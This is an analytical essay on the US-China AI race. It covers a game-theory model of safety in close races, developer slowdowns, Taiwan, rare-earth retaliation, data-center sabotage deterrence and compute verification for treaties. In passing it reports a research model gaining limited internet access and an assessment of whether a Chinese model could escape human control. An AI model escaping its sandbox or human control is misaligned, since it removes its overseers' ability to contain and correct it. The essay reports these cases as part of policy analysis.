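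Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has two options:

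Let the leader win: s × (1 − e)

Cut safety and win: s − Δ

The second team has no reason to cut its safety as long as the first value is at least as large as the second. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2 and 40% with a lead of 0.6. Close races are more dangerous because the leader can't take many precautions without losing. Halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster as much as doubling the lead.

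The table gives the average chance of disaster when teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that range, a team can make up for even the largest difference in capability by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
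| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. So does more information, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting safety could win the race.

Chip restrictions widen the lead, but if they also make China more hostile, they raise enmity, the other part of the formula. If both double, the leader has no more room for safety than before.

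The lead that matters is also the one over the nearest rival, which for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is another American company, and keeping chips from China does nothing to widen it. A supporter of the restrictions could answer that American companies mind losing to each other much less than China minds losing to them. Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity, but that assumption is easy to change. An American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese rival 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1 would allow only 0.4, so the Chinese rival would set the limit despite being further behind.

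The model has one finish line and no agreements between teams, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety a six-month lead would add. It does show that a lead gives the leader room to be cautious, but the leader still has to choose caution.

### Have American developers slowed down?

AI companies have slowed down, but not by much. Anthropic, for example, delayed the wide release of Mythos. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

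Six weeks is 17 to 35% of a lead of four to eight months. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The US government, not the developers, caused an earlier interruption in June, when two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

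A common argument against slowing down further is that China would not do the same. Chinese developers' record on safety is poor but improving. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021 that found developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of them. In recent weeks, however, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks. DeepSeek had another organization assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thorbecke also points out that the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear machines it can't control.

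These steps weaken the case that only an American lead can keep AI safe. They don't show that Chinese companies would stay careful if they were ahead, since a company that is behind gives up less by holding back a dangerous ability.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes the dies for most of the world's advanced AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Critics worry that the restrictions make a war there more likely. If China can't buy the best chips from those factories, it loses less if a war shuts them down. It might also see a blockade as a way to stop an American lead that it can't match. According to the data site Voronoi, a large Chinese exercise called Justice Mission 2025 simulated blockades of the island's main ports.

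A rough calculation gives the size of that temptation. In March 2026, the United States had roughly 14.5 million H100e to China's 2 million, or 7.2 times as much. Suppose that Taiwan's factories had then closed for a year, that the United States got no new AI chips, and that China kept making 1.1 million H100e a year:

14.5 ÷ (2.0 + 1.1) ≈ 4.7

The American lead would shrink by about a third but remain large. This estimate overstates the drop, because TSMC also has a factory in Arizona and Huawei depends on foreign parts.

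China's economy would also suffer more than this comparison of AI chips suggests. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model both a crisis over Taiwan and a separation of the two economies. The semiconductor trade includes much more than AI chips, and Chinese factories put huge numbers of ordinary imported chips into phones, cars and appliances. Restrictions on only the most advanced chips leave most of China's exposure in place, so Beijing still has a strong reason to avoid a war.

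China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the AI race. At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Xi warned Trump to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The AI race may make Taiwan more important, but it is unlikely to decide whether China attacks.

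### Retaliation through rare earths

China has already retaliated against US export controls. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its controls to affiliates of companies it had already restricted, China announced much broader licensing rules for rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, weapons and factory machines. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

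The second threat worked. After trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. They extended the results of those talks at the September 2026 summit, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). BIS's affiliate rule is still suspended. Rare earths have therefore given Beijing some influence over how far Washington can restrict exports.

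Even with that influence, China did not get Washington to drop its main chip restrictions, and BIS still issued its rule on rented computing in November 2026. Using rare earths as a threat also encourages other countries to open mines and refineries, just as American restrictions encourage China to build chip factories. The threat is strongest now and should weaken as other suppliers grow, although refineries take years to build.

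### Large data centers as targets

A country that can't catch up might try to slow the leader down by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that no major power would accept a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that each could stop the other by sabotage. A state could begin with spying, move on to covert damage and cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. In their theory, each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any attempt to dominate. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

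If they are right, a large American lead may be less useful than it looks, because the wider it gets, the more reason China has to attack. The largest sites are also easy to find. The five largest American ones have about 4.9 million H100e between them. If the world's compute has kept growing 2.6-fold a year since March, the United States had about 27.5 million H100e by late November:

4.9 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 18%

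At that growth rate, the country would replace the lost compute in about two and a half months. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly or destroy many smaller sites as well. Destroying one site could still ruin a training run in progress.

Deterrence also depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. A data center looks much the same from outside whether it runs a chatbot or trains a system that could threaten China, and neither government has said what would provoke an attack. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a rival could misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. If both countries prepared to sabotage each other's data centers, an ordinary break-in could look like the start of an attack.

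Hendrycks and his co-authors argue against using a lead to seek control over China, which is a different aim from keeping a lead for defense. They don't conclude that the United States should share its chips. They favor tighter security for AI chips and more chipmaking in the United States, partly because of the danger to Taiwan.

### What an agreement could count

The restrictions could also make agreements harder to reach by deepening distrust. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators saw Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign that it feared losing, and that they expected more restrictions whatever happened. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is nevertheless the rational choice for each country. But restraint is attractive only if each country can check that the other is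 complying. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that outsiders could audit limits on advanced AI development.

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which need buildings, power lines and cooling. Two countries could declare their large sites, check each other's declarations against satellite images and electricity use, and let inspectors count the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check what the chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and inspectors would check these records against a history of training runs kept by the developer.

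The records are useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. A secret Chinese site with 250,000 H100e is possible. Suppose that an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and that the site ran at 30% of its theoretical 16-bit speed:

250,000 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.30 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.35 million seconds, or 16 days

Such a site could exceed the limit in a little over two weeks. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near big dams, where heavy electricity use would look normal. A smelter would explain the power lines but not the cooling towers. Any fixed limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If efficiency triples every year, then two years from now 10²⁶ operations will achieve what takes nine times as many today.

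Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory as well as look for buildings. This is feasible for new chips, because only a few companies make them, but much harder for smuggled ones. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled compute is more than ten times the compute of the largest known Chinese site.

If the United States prevented chip smuggling, Chinese compute would be easier to count. Restricting rentals may make it harder, because American inspectors can reach chips in a Malaysian data center but not the Chinese-made chips that replace them.

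Arms control offers a precedent for accepting less than full verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and allowed tests underground. A comparable AI agreement would cover only the largest sites. It would not prevent all dangerous work, but it could slow the largest training runs, which American companies are best placed to carry out. The United States would therefore give up more than China at first, which may make it hard to win support for such an agreement in Washington.

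### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Official contacts are far from that stage. The two governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue.

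During Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

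The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 added little. Xi said AI should always remain under human control, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Bessent went further, saying both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action that used AI. Thorbecke called this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation", and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

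Bureaucracy is one obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in advanced AI, none of which is clearly in charge of testing models or negotiating with China. China has a similar problem with its ministries and security services.

Export controls may hinder safety talks less than critics fear. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping the controls out of those talks, and starting with narrow technical problems before moving to firm limits. The governments seem to be keeping the two issues separate. The American rule on rented computing took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. But this separation also keeps compute off the agenda, and none of the eight outcomes that Xinhua listed in September mentions chips or data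 centers.
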